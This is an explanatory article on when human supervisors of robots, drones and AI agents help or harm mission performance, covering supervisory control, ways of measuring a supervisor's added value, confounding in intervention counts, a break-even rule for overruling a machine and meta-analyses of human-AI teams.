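# When human intervention helps or harms a supervised autonomous system

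## What supervised autonomy is and what counts as an intervention

In supervised autonomy, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person, the supervisor, monitors it and can step in. The machine may be a drone, an underwater vehicle, a search robot, a driverless car or software that acts on a user's behalf. An intervention is any input by the supervisor that changes what the machine would otherwise have done. Researchers try to find out when an intervention is likely to rescue a mission and when it is likely to spoil one that was going well.

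Engineers have long studied this arrangement as supervisory control, a concept that comes largely from Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay that covers the field's history only up to 1985, Sheridan (2020) compares the person to someone supervising a human subordinate. The supervisor sets goals and constraints, and the machine does the work with its own sensors, memory and actuators, reports back and accepts new instructions. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) includes in its definition that contact between the two is intermittent. Sheridan's *Automation* lists six things a supervisor does: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. How often a supervisor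 needs to intervene depends partly on the earlier steps. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, points out that a supervisor who has planned badly or given poor instructions will have more to correct.

### One person and several search robots

The Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good running example. Teams sent robots into unknown underground terrain to find as many planted objects as possible, much as rescuers would look for survivors after a disaster. Only one person per team could direct the robots during a run. *CERBERUS* (2022), a paper by the eventual winning team about the early rounds, says this rule was meant to keep human intervention low and force the robots to be highly autonomous.

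*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a supervisor who watched a shared map showing each robot's position and current mode, opened a camera stream when something needed a closer look, and assigned or changed tasks. In the first round, held in tunnels, the supervisor had told each robot where to go and how to get there. Over the later rounds, the job shifted towards coordinating the group, with little attention to how any single robot moved.

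A supervisor can give very few commands in an hour. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a timeline of one team's 60-minute final competition run with four robots. The supervisor drove robots by hand only to launch all four and in five later interventions. The supervisor also told one robot to drop two communication beacons and told another to return home three times, each time while also steering it through fog. The supervisor spent the rest of the hour watching live video, reviewing the robots' reports of objects and passing them to DARPA. The paper calls the interventions crucial to the result, which may well be right, but a single run cannot show how the robots would have scored without them.

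Supervised autonomy differs from both manual remote control and full autonomy. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, treats manual remote control as an extension of a person's senses and hands to a distant place, so that the machine moves when the person moves it. This takes many people. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) contrasts the single supervisor of the underground competition with traditional exploration missions, in which a team of operators and scientists controls one rover. Under full autonomy, nobody can intervene.

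Researchers have distinguished levels between these extremes since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* examined how remote control varies with the degree of automation. A widely used scale, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini reproduce, has ten levels. At level 1 the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts regardless of human input. A mission can move up and down this scale. The supervisor in the fog went from watching to driving and back within the hour, so "supervised autonomy" describes the mission as a whole better than any one minute of it. A supervised robot may behave exactly like a fully autonomous one for long stretches, but it differs in that someone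 could still change its course.

### How deep an intervention reaches

Interventions differ in how much of the machine's decision-making they replace. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe drone control as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the middle one handles navigation (routes, timing, areas to avoid), and the outermost manages the mission. The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since the aircraft must stay in flight to navigate and carry out its mission.

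The shallowest interventions change goals or priorities. They change the objective function, the formula that the planner (the software that assigns tasks and routes to the vehicles) uses to score plans. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators in a simulation choose which of five quantities mattered most at the moment, including area covered, targets tracked and fuel saved, and the planner worked out everything else. Choosing area coverage, for instance, raised its weight in the formula from 0.05 to 1.

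Editing a plan goes further. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, reported in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues let operators add a search task in a neglected part of the map or try dragging an unassigned task into the schedule. The planner rebuilt the schedule, or returned the task if time, fuel or more urgent work ruled it out. Operators could request a search of a particular place but could not choose which vehicle carried it out.

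Placing a waypoint, a spot on the map that one particular robot must reach, takes the choice of destination away from the planner as well. The winning underground team did this only as a last resort, and the robot still found its own path. Under manual control, the person also chooses the path and enters the innermost control loop. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that flying by hand takes so much attention that little remains for navigation or the mission, and they connect such misplaced attention with numerous crashes of the Predator, a US military drone. A person in charge of four robots who steers one through fog leaves the other three unwatched.

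Stopping the machine overrides all of its decisions. A command to return home overrides less, because it ends the search but lets the robot handle the journey. How much an intervention overrides doesn't determine how much effort it takes. Stopping the machine may take one click, whereas carefully revising its priorities can take minutes.

An intervention at any of these depths may be an override, which replaces a decision the machine has already made. Recalling a robot in the middle of its search is an override, but telling it to drop a beacon on the way may only add a task.

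### Inputs the system cannot do without

Much of what supervisors do falls outside this list because the system cannot proceed without it. These required inputs do not count as interventions, since counting them would credit the supervisor with work that the designers did not automate. In the simulator of Cummings, How and colleagues, the operator had to approve every plan before the vehicles received it, classify each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and approve each weapon launch. The underground teams also had required inputs. On the CERBERUS team, for example, the supervisor approved or discarded the objects that the robots had detected.

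Whether an act counts as an intervention depends on the system's design. Under management by consent, roughly level 5 on the ten-level scale, the machine needs the supervisor's approval before it acts, so silence stops it. Under management by exception, roughly level 6, the machine acts unless someone overrules it.

An intervention is missed when the machine needs correction and the supervisor does not give it in time. In the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system, running under management by exception, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution, worked with confusing and often incorrect displays, and said they lacked training. They did not use the veto, so they made no intervention. They supplied no required input either, because the system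 needed none to proceed. Had the computer been right, the same silence would have been sound supervision, so an observer who logs only what operators do must also know whether the machine was right to identify a missed intervention.

A person who approves a plan without looking at it acts but does not intervene. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators could accept, reject or replace plans proposed by unmanned combat aircraft. The operators began "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the aircraft struck more non-targets under the higher levels of automation. Each automatic acceptance was a required input because the aircraft were waiting for it, but it was not an intervention because the machine's own plan went ahead. Someone counting clicks would have thought the operators were busy and engaged. To approximate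 the machine working alone, Cummings, How and colleagues had one operator play a "perfectly obedient" human who accepted every proposal, usually within half a second.

The supervisor can also intervene through the same approval screen, by rejecting or amending the proposal so that the vehicles do something they would not otherwise have done. Two cases are less clear. A slow approval changes when the plan starts but not the plan itself, and it seems fairest to attribute that delay to the approval requirement. Target classification is harder to place, because the machine has made no proposal for the person to accept or refuse, yet a wrong label can send a missile at a friend. It is still a required input, so a fair comparison of a system with and without interventions needs such inputs to be equally fast and accurate in both conditions.

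### Why designers keep a supervisor

Sheridan argued for keeping people in charge of remote machines because many tasks are too unpredictable to program in advance, and others come up so rarely that a special device for them would cost too much. Planning software has a narrower version of this problem. Clare and colleagues explain that an optimisation algorithm considers only the quantifiable variables its designers judged critical when they built it. Engineers call such software brittle because it performs well until something outside its formula matters, and then it keeps optimising the wrong thing. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, expect any computerised problem-solver to be brittle, since its model of a complex real-world task is likely to be incomplete.

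The planner that Cummings, How and colleagues tested has gaps of this kind, which they acknowledge. It tracked uncertainty about where the targets were but not about the vehicles' own health, so it could not distinguish a drone with a failing engine from a sound one. It also searched for paths only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with path length. A promising area on the far side of the map could therefore go unsearched until a person added a task there. This second gap is shortsightedness more than brittleness, but the remedy is the same. The planner could, however, schedule ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second, while problems of that type can take people minutes or hours.

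Adding more variables to the formula helps only up to a point. Clare and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for a satellite network and argued that it is hard to write down in advance everything a human planner cares about. Clare and colleagues also describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which people planned drone missions with an algorithm's help. Their instructions were to maximise the value of the targets and keep the mission short. By those two measures, participants made the best plans when they could not adjust the algorithm's priorities. They said afterwards that they had also considered other things, including how much risk they would tolerate. They may have seen something the score left out, or they may have made good plans worse. The experiment had only six participants, so it is weak evidence either way, but it shows how much the assessment of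 a supervisor can depend on the choice of score.

Human intervention can also harm a supervised system. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, observe that vehicles will keep improving while their supervisors' attention and memory stay the same, and that supervisors will still solve problems slowly, one step at a time. People also tire. Any input can introduce a mistake or delay the machines, and an intervention is harmful if it leaves the system worse off than it would have been without it. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, warn that operators can increase their own workload and keep a network of vehicles below its maximum capacity. More automation may not solve these problems because, as Cook and Smallman note, software that watches other software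 is one more thing for the supervisor to monitor.

Three terms for the supervisor's state of mind recur throughout this research:

- Situation awareness, in Mica Endsley's definition, is perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.
- Workload is the demand that the tasks place on the person's time and mental capacity.
- Trust, as John Lee and Katrina See define it, is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

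Sheridan was confident that some combination of people and machines does better than either alone. His claim is about the best combination, so it allows for many bad ones. Cummings, How and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had examined whether an operator improves or degrades the performance of a decentralised planner, one that runs on the vehicles themselves. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) still found it unclear what specifically an operator adds to what the robots can do alone, and reported 16 outdoor search missions run to find out.

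## How the value added by a person is defined and measured

To find out what a supervisor contributes, researchers compare two performances of one system. The value added is

V = P(system with interventions) − P(same system without them)

where P is the system's average score over many missions, for example the number of targets it finds. If V is positive, the interventions helped on balance. If it is negative, the machine would have done better without them. The subtraction is trivial, but researchers must first decide whose interventions to count in the first term and how much human help to leave in the second.

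Averaging over all participants estimates what a typical supervisor adds, whereas using only the best participants estimates what a good one can add. Cummings, How and colleagues compared a guided planner with an unguided one using only 9 of their 31 participants, those who reviewed new plans at the prompted intervals as instructed. These nine had performed significantly better than the other 22. The V from this comparison is therefore the value of a cooperative supervisor, which is probably higher than that of an average one.

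### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline, the machine working entirely alone, is often useless in practice. In the underground competition, the robots' detectors raised many false alarms, and the final allowed only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects. Robots that sent every detection to the judges would soon have used up their reports. Compared with those robots, a supervisor who only discarded false alarms, as the system required, would seem to add a great deal.

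To measure the value a person adds, researchers usually keep the human inputs a system requires and remove the rest. In the autonomous missions of *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, an operator still brought the robots to the starting point and confirmed correct detections, but could not fix a wrong label or position. A safety pilot followed each robot, ready to press an emergency stop. "Full autonomy" here means that the robots explored without human direction. That definition suits the comparison, but the results don't show how the robots would perform with nobody around.

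The "perfectly obedient" operator of Cummings, How and colleagues is a baseline of the same kind. Someone who accepts everything can approve a plan faster than someone who reads it first, so the baseline system lost less time to approvals than the supervised one. This makes V slightly too low as a measure of the interventions themselves.

The system also has to be tested under the same conditions with and without supervision. In the outdoor search missions, each operator did the supervised run first and the autonomous run second. Operators may have recognised objects more quickly in the second run because they had already worked through the course once. Switching the order for half the pairs would have shown whether this mattered.

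Studies of people working with AI tools often use a different baseline, the person working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call a gain over this baseline human augmentation. They use the term human-AI synergy only for a gain over whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI.

A team can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Suppose a person alone finds 45 of 100 targets, the machine alone finds 60, and the two together find 54. The team finds 9 more than the person but 6 fewer than the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a real case in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with an AI's predictions 69%, and the AI alone 73%. When the same experimenters used the same set-up for identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI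 alone 73%, and the team 90%, which is synergy because the team outperformed both.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and measured differences in performance in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Teams of a person and an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI, with teams scoring 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than the better of the two. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

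Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The rest can't show whether the AI would have done better without the person. These averages show that changing the baseline can turn a gain into a loss, but they don't predict what a supervisor of robots adds, because in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

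For supervised autonomy, the baseline for V should be the machine running without interventions. A person working alone can't always be tested as well, since nobody can drive four robots by hand at once. Where that test is possible, it is still worth running, because V can be positive even when manual control would do better. If the machine alone finds 60 targets, the supervised machine finds 70 and a person driving by hand finds 80, then V is 10, but driving by hand is still the best choice.

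### Four ways to express one gain

Even after researchers settle on a baseline, they can report the same result in several ways. Suppose the machine alone finds 60 of 100 targets and the supervised system finds 66.

| Expression of the gain | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 66 − 60 | 6 points |
| Share of the baseline | 6 ÷ 60 | 10% |
| Share of the mean of the two scores | 6 ÷ 63 | 9.5% |
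| Share of the remaining gap | 6 ÷ (100 − 60) | 15% |

Dividing the gain from adding a person by the machine's solo score makes gains look large when the machine does badly alone. Going from two targets to three, for example, is a 50% improvement. Dividing by the mean of the scores with and without the person treats the two conditions alike, so swapping them changes only the sign. The share of the remaining gap divides the gain by the most a person could add. If the machine alone finds 95 of 100 targets, a supervisor can add at most five, and one who adds all five scores 100%. This measure can be calculated only when the total number of targets is known, as it is in an experiment but not in a real rescue.

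The outdoor search missions show how much these figures can differ. The supervised robots found 90 of 96 objects and the autonomous ones found 81. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* reports the difference as 10.52%, which is 9 divided by the mean of 85.5. The same result is also a gain of 9.4 percentage points, an 11.1% gain over the autonomous baseline, or 60% of the 15 objects that the autonomous robots missed. All four figures are correct, but a reader who compares 60% from one study with 10.52% from another will see a large difference in benefit where there may be none.

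### The value of a single intervention

V for a whole mission gives only the net effect of a supervisor who may save one robot, send another into a dead end and waste a third one's time. Working out when a supervisor should step in requires the value of a single intervention, which is the chance of success if the supervisor intervenes at that moment minus the chance if the supervisor doesn't. Since the supervisor can't both intervene and not intervene, researchers have to reconstruct or estimate the outcome that didn't happen, called the counterfactual.

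In software, researchers can replay a situation with and without the intervention. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this with AI agents that handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. Before any irreversible action, such as a refund, a supervisor could replace the agent's planned action with another, but only once per run and without knowing how the run would end. The researchers then restored the exact state before that step and let the agent continue five times after the replacement and five times after its original action. The value of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates.

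The second set of runs is needed because an agent sometimes recovers by itself on another try. If it succeeds in four of five runs after the correction and in one of five after its original action, the correction adds 60 percentage points to the success rate. Without the second set, the supervisor would get credit for 80. Canale and Soulis used only runs that nearly always ended the same way on replay, so their figures describe clear-cut cases. Their supervisors were AI models rather than people. One model was among the best at repairing a failure after seeing the whole run, but the weakest of five at stepping in during the run. If people are similar, a supervisor who explains a failed mission well afterwards may have been of little use during it.

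Replay also works for simulated robots. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of a simulated robot arm every few steps and ran it on from each point, with and without a scripted recovery manoeuvre in which the arm froze, backed off and tried again. In one setting, the robot failed 66 tasks. In 14 of these, it had at least an even chance of success from some saved point if left to continue. The number rose to 34 when the recovery manoeuvre was also an option. In other settings, the manoeuvre made success less likely. The value of stepping in therefore depends on what the supervisor can do as well as on how much trouble the robot is in. The researchers also checked that a restored run without random disturbances repeated the original, because errors in restoring the state could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the intervention.

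Replay is less exact on real roads. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how engineers at the driverless car company Waymo simulated the few seconds after a test driver took over, as if the driver had not done so. They started from the recorded movements of the car and everyone around it, and looked for collisions and near misses. The simulation must predict how other people would have reacted to the car, such as whether a cyclist would have noticed it and swerved. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that this is difficult. Errors in these predictions are tolerable over a few seconds but would accumulate over a one-hour search.

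Researchers can also fill in the missing outcome from other cases. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme describe each vehicle with two sets of probabilities, one for how its state changes while the operator attends to it and one for how it changes during neglect. The record of neglect stops when the operator returns, so they propose completing it by either simulating the vehicle's own logic or using the continuation from another occasion when a vehicle passed through the same states. The second method can overstate how well vehicles perform without the operator. If operators return sooner to vehicles that look troubled, the long records of neglect will come mostly from vehicles that were doing fine.

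A full replay is impossible with a human supervisor because nobody can restore the person's memory to its earlier state. Someone who has watched a robot get stuck in a side passage will look out for it the second time. Instead, the software could grant a random half of the supervisor's requests to take over and refuse the rest. The average difference in outcomes between the two groups estimates the value of interventions at the moments supervisors choose. Nobody could do this when a real robot is about to hit a person, but it would be harmless in a simulator. Refused supervisors may ask again a minute later and get permission, which confuses the comparison unless researchers group the cases by the first answer. The design also leaves out missed interventions because it covers only moments when a supervisor asked to take over.

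### Why counting interventions misleads

Existing mission logs can be used to compare missions that had many interventions with missions that had few, which is simple to do. But supervisors tend to step in when a mission is already going badly, so this comparison can easily make helpful interventions look harmful.

Suppose half of all missions are easy and half are hard. Without help, the machine succeeds in 90% of the easy missions and 30% of the hard ones. The supervisor never intervenes in the easy missions but intervenes often in the hard ones, which raises their success rate to 50%. The interventions therefore add 20 percentage points to the success rate in hard missions and 10 points overall. Yet missions with many interventions succeed only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for missions with none, so a simple comparison makes the interventions look harmful. Statisticians call this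 confounding, because the difficulty of the mission affects both the number of interventions and the result.

The 2008 report *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall and Cummings, describes a simulator study in which operators sent vehicles into a maze to collect objects and lost any vehicle still inside when time ran out. Operators with eight vehicles rerouted them far more often in the last minute than in the minutes before, because they had sent too many in, noticed late and tried to get them out, often without success. A count of commands would link rerouting with lost vehicles, but the mistake that caused the losses was sending in too many, and the late rerouting may well have saved a few.

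*Q-OIL* (2026) reports a pilot study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot arm. They intervened when the robot seemed to be progressing slowly, which is also when a robot is more likely to fail. Their corrections were worse than those of a reference controller that the researchers had trained for each task. An experiment that replaces people's corrections with ideal ones would therefore measure the potential value of intervention and overstate the value that people add.

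Confounding can also make a supervisor seem more helpful than they are. Supervisors make some optional interventions, such as adding a search task, when the mission is quiet, so these are associated with good results whether or not they help. Comparing missions of equal difficulty reduces confounding in both directions, but only if researchers can measure difficulty before the supervisor acts. That measure may be incomplete, because a supervisor may react to something on the video that isn't logged.

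The number of interventions depends on what researchers count as one intervention. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control in city navigation, simulated takeovers of different lengths. Longer takeovers led to fewer takeovers, because one long takeover covered several moments that would otherwise have triggered new ones, but total time under human control rose. A developer could therefore report fewer interventions for a robot that needs more human time.

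Success after an intervention also needs its own label. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a robot that misses a mug, receives a correction from an operator and then completes the task by itself. The survey counts this as an assisted episode. It recommends that logs separate the periods before, during and after a takeover and record both the action the robot proposed and the action it carried out. Anyone replaying the case without the operator would need the proposed action.

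### Missions with several goals

A single V requires a single score, but most missions have several goals, and a supervisor may help with one and hinder another. In the outdoor search missions, the supervised teams made their first detection sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. But they took longer to look at the images the robots sent back, 1 minute 43 seconds instead of 1 minute 8 seconds. Directing robots presumably left the operators less time to check their finds.

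Changing the division of work can also improve some scores while worsening others. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien had pairs of people search a simulated disaster site with 24 robots. Some pairs set the robots' routes, and others let the robots plan their own. This compares two amounts of human control, so it does not measure V. Pairs with self-planning robots found 15.9 victims on average instead of 12.3, and marked their positions more accurately. They also took longer to mark a victim after selecting the robot, and more often let victims leave the camera view unmarked, about 70 times instead of 43. The number of victims found per square metre hardly differed, so the gain came from covering more ground. Whether the self-planning robots were better depends on whether the rescuers wanted to find more people or to miss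 fewer of those who appeared on camera.

Researchers can combine the goals into one number, but the result then depends on how they weight each goal. Crandall and Cummings scored a mission as objects collected minus vehicles lost, so one vehicle was worth one object. Suppose a supervised mission collects 12 objects and loses three vehicles, while the same system without interventions collects 10 and loses one. Both score 9, so V is zero. If a vehicle is worth five objects, the scores are −3 and 5, so V is −8 and the supervisor has done serious harm. If a vehicle is worth half an object, V is +1. The choice of weight alone can change the sign of V, so it is safer to report each goal separately and show how the total depends on the weights.

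The value a supervisor adds is harder to measure when the supervisor can change the planner's weights during the mission, as operators could in the study by Clare and colleagues. An operator who tells the planner to favour area coverage may lower the score under the original weights and raise it under the new ones. Scoring by the original weights is fairer if the operator was supposed to serve fixed goals, but it penalises good supervision if the operator's job was to notice that the goals had changed.

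### Costs that most scores leave out

Supervision takes a person's time, which mission scores rarely include. In the outdoor search missions, the operators rated their mental demand and effort significantly higher when they were allowed to intervene. AURA measures the demand on the supervisor more directly, as the percentage of time under human control. Canale and Soulis subtract five points for every intervention, so one that raises the chance of success by four points counts as a small loss. The choice of five is arbitrary. The penalty should depend on what else the supervisor could be doing, and should be higher for someone with three other robots to watch.

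Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead convert everything into the expected cost of completing a task, including restarts and repeated attempts. A needless stop raises that cost because it discards a run that was about to succeed. This measure therefore bears on how often a supervisor can be wrong and still add value.

Rare disasters are the hardest harm to include, because small experiments almost never contain one. Suppose a machine working alone is wrecked once in 1,000 missions, a wreck is as bad as 5,000 missed targets, and a supervisor always prevents it. That protection is worth an average of five targets per mission, nearly as much as the six-target gain in the earlier example. Yet twelve test missions without the supervisor would pass without a wreck about 99% of the time, and the supervisor's measured value would then leave out this protection. A small experiment would also usually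 miss the harm done by a supervisor who very occasionally causes a wreck by taking over.

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so researchers can count those instead. In the outdoor search missions, the researchers counted emergency stops, and the supervised robots went longer between them. But the safety pilots also stopped robots that had fallen over or got stuck, so the count includes ordinary breakdowns as well as averted disasters.

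## When overruling the machine pays on average

A supervisor who steps in may fix a wrong decision or spoil a correct one. A better machine leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to spoil, so the same person can improve the results of a mediocre machine and worsen those of a good one. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate when intervention starts to do more harm than good.

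### A break-even rule

Suppose the machine makes many separate decisions, each either right or wrong, and is right with probability a. Four more quantities describe the supervisor:

- h is the share of the machine's errors on which the supervisor steps in.
- c is the share of interventions on errors that repair the error.
- f is the share of the machine's correct decisions on which the supervisor steps in.
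- d is the share of interventions on correct decisions that spoil the decision.

The machine errs in a share 1 − a of its decisions, and the supervisor turns a fraction hc of these errors into successes. It is right in the remaining share a, and the supervisor turns a fraction fd of these successes into failures. The value added, which is performance with interventions minus performance without them, is therefore

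V = (1 − a)hc − afd

If a machine is right 80% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain 200 errors. A supervisor who steps in on 60% of the errors (h = 0.6) and repairs 70% of those (c = 0.7) acts on 120 errors and repairs 84. If the supervisor also steps in on 10% of the 800 correct decisions (f = 0.1) and spoils half of those (d = 0.5), that's 80 interventions and 40 new errors. The net gain is 44 correct decisions per 1,000, or 4.4 percentage points.

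If the machine is right 95% of the time, it makes only 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the supervisor repairs 21 of them. The supervisor also spoils about 47.5 of the 950 correct decisions. The same person, working exactly as before, now lowers the system's accuracy by 2.65 percentage points.

| Machine is right | Errors repaired per 1,000 decisions | Correct decisions spoiled per 1,000 | Value added |
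|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 40 | +4.4 points |
| 90% | 42 | 45 | −0.3 points |
| 95% | 21 | 47.5 | −2.65 points |
| 99% | 4.2 | 49.5 | −4.5 points |

The balance turns where the two terms are equal, at a = hc ÷ (hc + fd), which is 0.42 ÷ 0.47, or about 0.89. The same condition can be written as odds:

a ÷ (1 − a) = (h ÷ f) × (c ÷ d)

In the example the right-hand side is 6 × 1.4 = 8.4, so the supervisor breaks even with a machine that makes 8.4 correct decisions for every error. The break-even point depends on how selective the supervisor is, not on how often they step in. A supervisor who halves both h and f still breaks even when the machine is right about 89% of the time, but the gains below that point and the losses above it are half as large. A supervisor who can't tell good decisions from bad ones steps in equally often on both, so h ÷ f is 1. With the same c and d, this supervisor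 helps only if the machine is right less than about 58% of the time.

So far, a repaired error and a spoiled success have counted equally. This is reasonable if both end the same way, for example with a wrongly identified target, but not if the machine's errors wreck robots while a needless intervention only wastes a few minutes. If preventing a failure matters w times as much as avoiding a spoiled success, stepping in helps on average when w(1 − a)hc is greater than afd. At a = 0.95, w must exceed about 2.3. At a = 0.99, it must exceed about 12, which is still easy to reach when the choice is between a crash and a short delay.

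In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions. Even where an AI is more accurate and cheaper on average, it may be worth keeping people in the process if they reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. A supervisor who catches 60% of all errors might still fail this condition by catching almost none of the disastrous ones, so this argument depends on the value of h for disastrous errors.

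### What the rule holds fixed

The formula for V is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of right-or-wrong decisions once someone has measured the five quantities. Raising a from 0.80 to 0.95 while holding the other four fixed assumes that they don't change with a.

Of these, h is the least safe to hold constant. People may check a machine less when it is nearly always right. There is a hint of this in the experiment with unmanned combat aircraft, where operators began to accept proposals automatically because the proposals were usually correct. Suppose h falls from 0.6 to 0.3 as the machine improves to 95%. The supervisor then lowers the success rate by 3.7 points instead of 2.65, and preventing a failure has to matter about 4.5 times as much as spoiling a success before stepping in helps on balance. Holding h constant therefore probably overstates the value of supervising a very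 good machine.

But someone who checks less may also interfere less. If f halves along with h, the loss at 95% shrinks to about 1.3 points. If f alone falls below about 4.4%, with h still at 0.6, the supervisor adds value again. An operator who learns to interfere less with a good machine can therefore stop doing harm without getting better at finding its errors.

h is not always larger than f. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A supervisor who behaved like this would do worse than one who intervened at random.

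The repair rate c could rise or fall as engineers fix the common faults. It would fall if the remaining errors were mostly hard cases that people also get wrong. It would rise if they were mostly lapses that any person would spot, such as a robot stopping in front of a hanging plastic sheet because it has classified the sheet as a wall. Engineers can't tell from average accuracy which kind of error remains.

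The rule also treats decisions as independent, but a supervisor who corrects one robot stops watching the others, and one spoiled decision can lead to several more. It leaves out the supervisor's time. All of these omissions make the rule overstate the benefit of frequent intervention, though a timely repair can prevent a chain of later errors.

### What pooled experiments show

The best-known evidence on the average effect is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task. They found 74 papers, which yielded 370 effect sizes. On average, the combination scored 0.23 lower on the standardised scale than whichever of the two was better alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

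The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. The second figure is the closest match to a negative V, because it compares the combination with the machine alone. In the first group, V is positive and larger than the gain over people, because the AI was weaker than the people.

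The break-even rule predicts this pattern, but accuracy alone can't fully explain it. In the hotel-review and bird experiments described earlier, the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, yet adding people lowered accuracy by 4 points for the reviews and raised it by 17 for the birds. Since a is 0.73 in both tasks, the difference must come from the other four quantities. To produce a 17-point gain for the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. For the reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers.

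Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. In the rule's terms, skill at the task raises h ÷ f. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the two cases well. If it is right, a supervisor's accuracy without the machine's help is worth measuring even if nobody plans to replace the machine with a person.

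The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which made up about 85% of the effect sizes. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations gained an average of 0.19, but this came from only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Overruling a machine is usually closer to choosing between options than to creating something. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answer reliably changed the overall result.

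These averages may not fully carry over to supervised machines, because the people in these experiments nearly always made the final decision themselves, whereas a supervisor of robots lets most of the machine's decisions stand. The supervisor therefore has fewer chances to spoil a correct decision, and perhaps fewer chances to catch a wrong one.

#### Replies and newer studies

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been correct, so participants had little way to find out when the AI tends to fail.

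Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. The combinations in those conditions scored 0.12 above the better of the two working alone, compared with 0.17 below it in conditions without feedback. Neither average was clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differed from each other was tentative. The contrast was stronger where the AI also explained its answers, with combinations scoring 0.30 above the better partner with feedback and 0.31 below it without. But only 24 effect sizes had both feedback and explanations, and no experiment had varied feedback alone. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

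If they are right, the 2024 average understates what an experienced supervisor could do. However, this is hard to apply to supervision because classification experiments show participants the correct answer, while a supervisor who stops a robot doesn't find out whether it would have been fine. Supervisors may therefore keep overruling correct decisions for a long time without noticing, unless someone replays the cases for them.

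Another possible objection is that the experiments are old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis finds no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the losses were disappearing as AI systems and experiments improved. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues makes this less likely. It hardly overlaps with the older set of studies and finds an average loss of 0.35 across 54 experiments. Leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss to 0.20, which is still clear.

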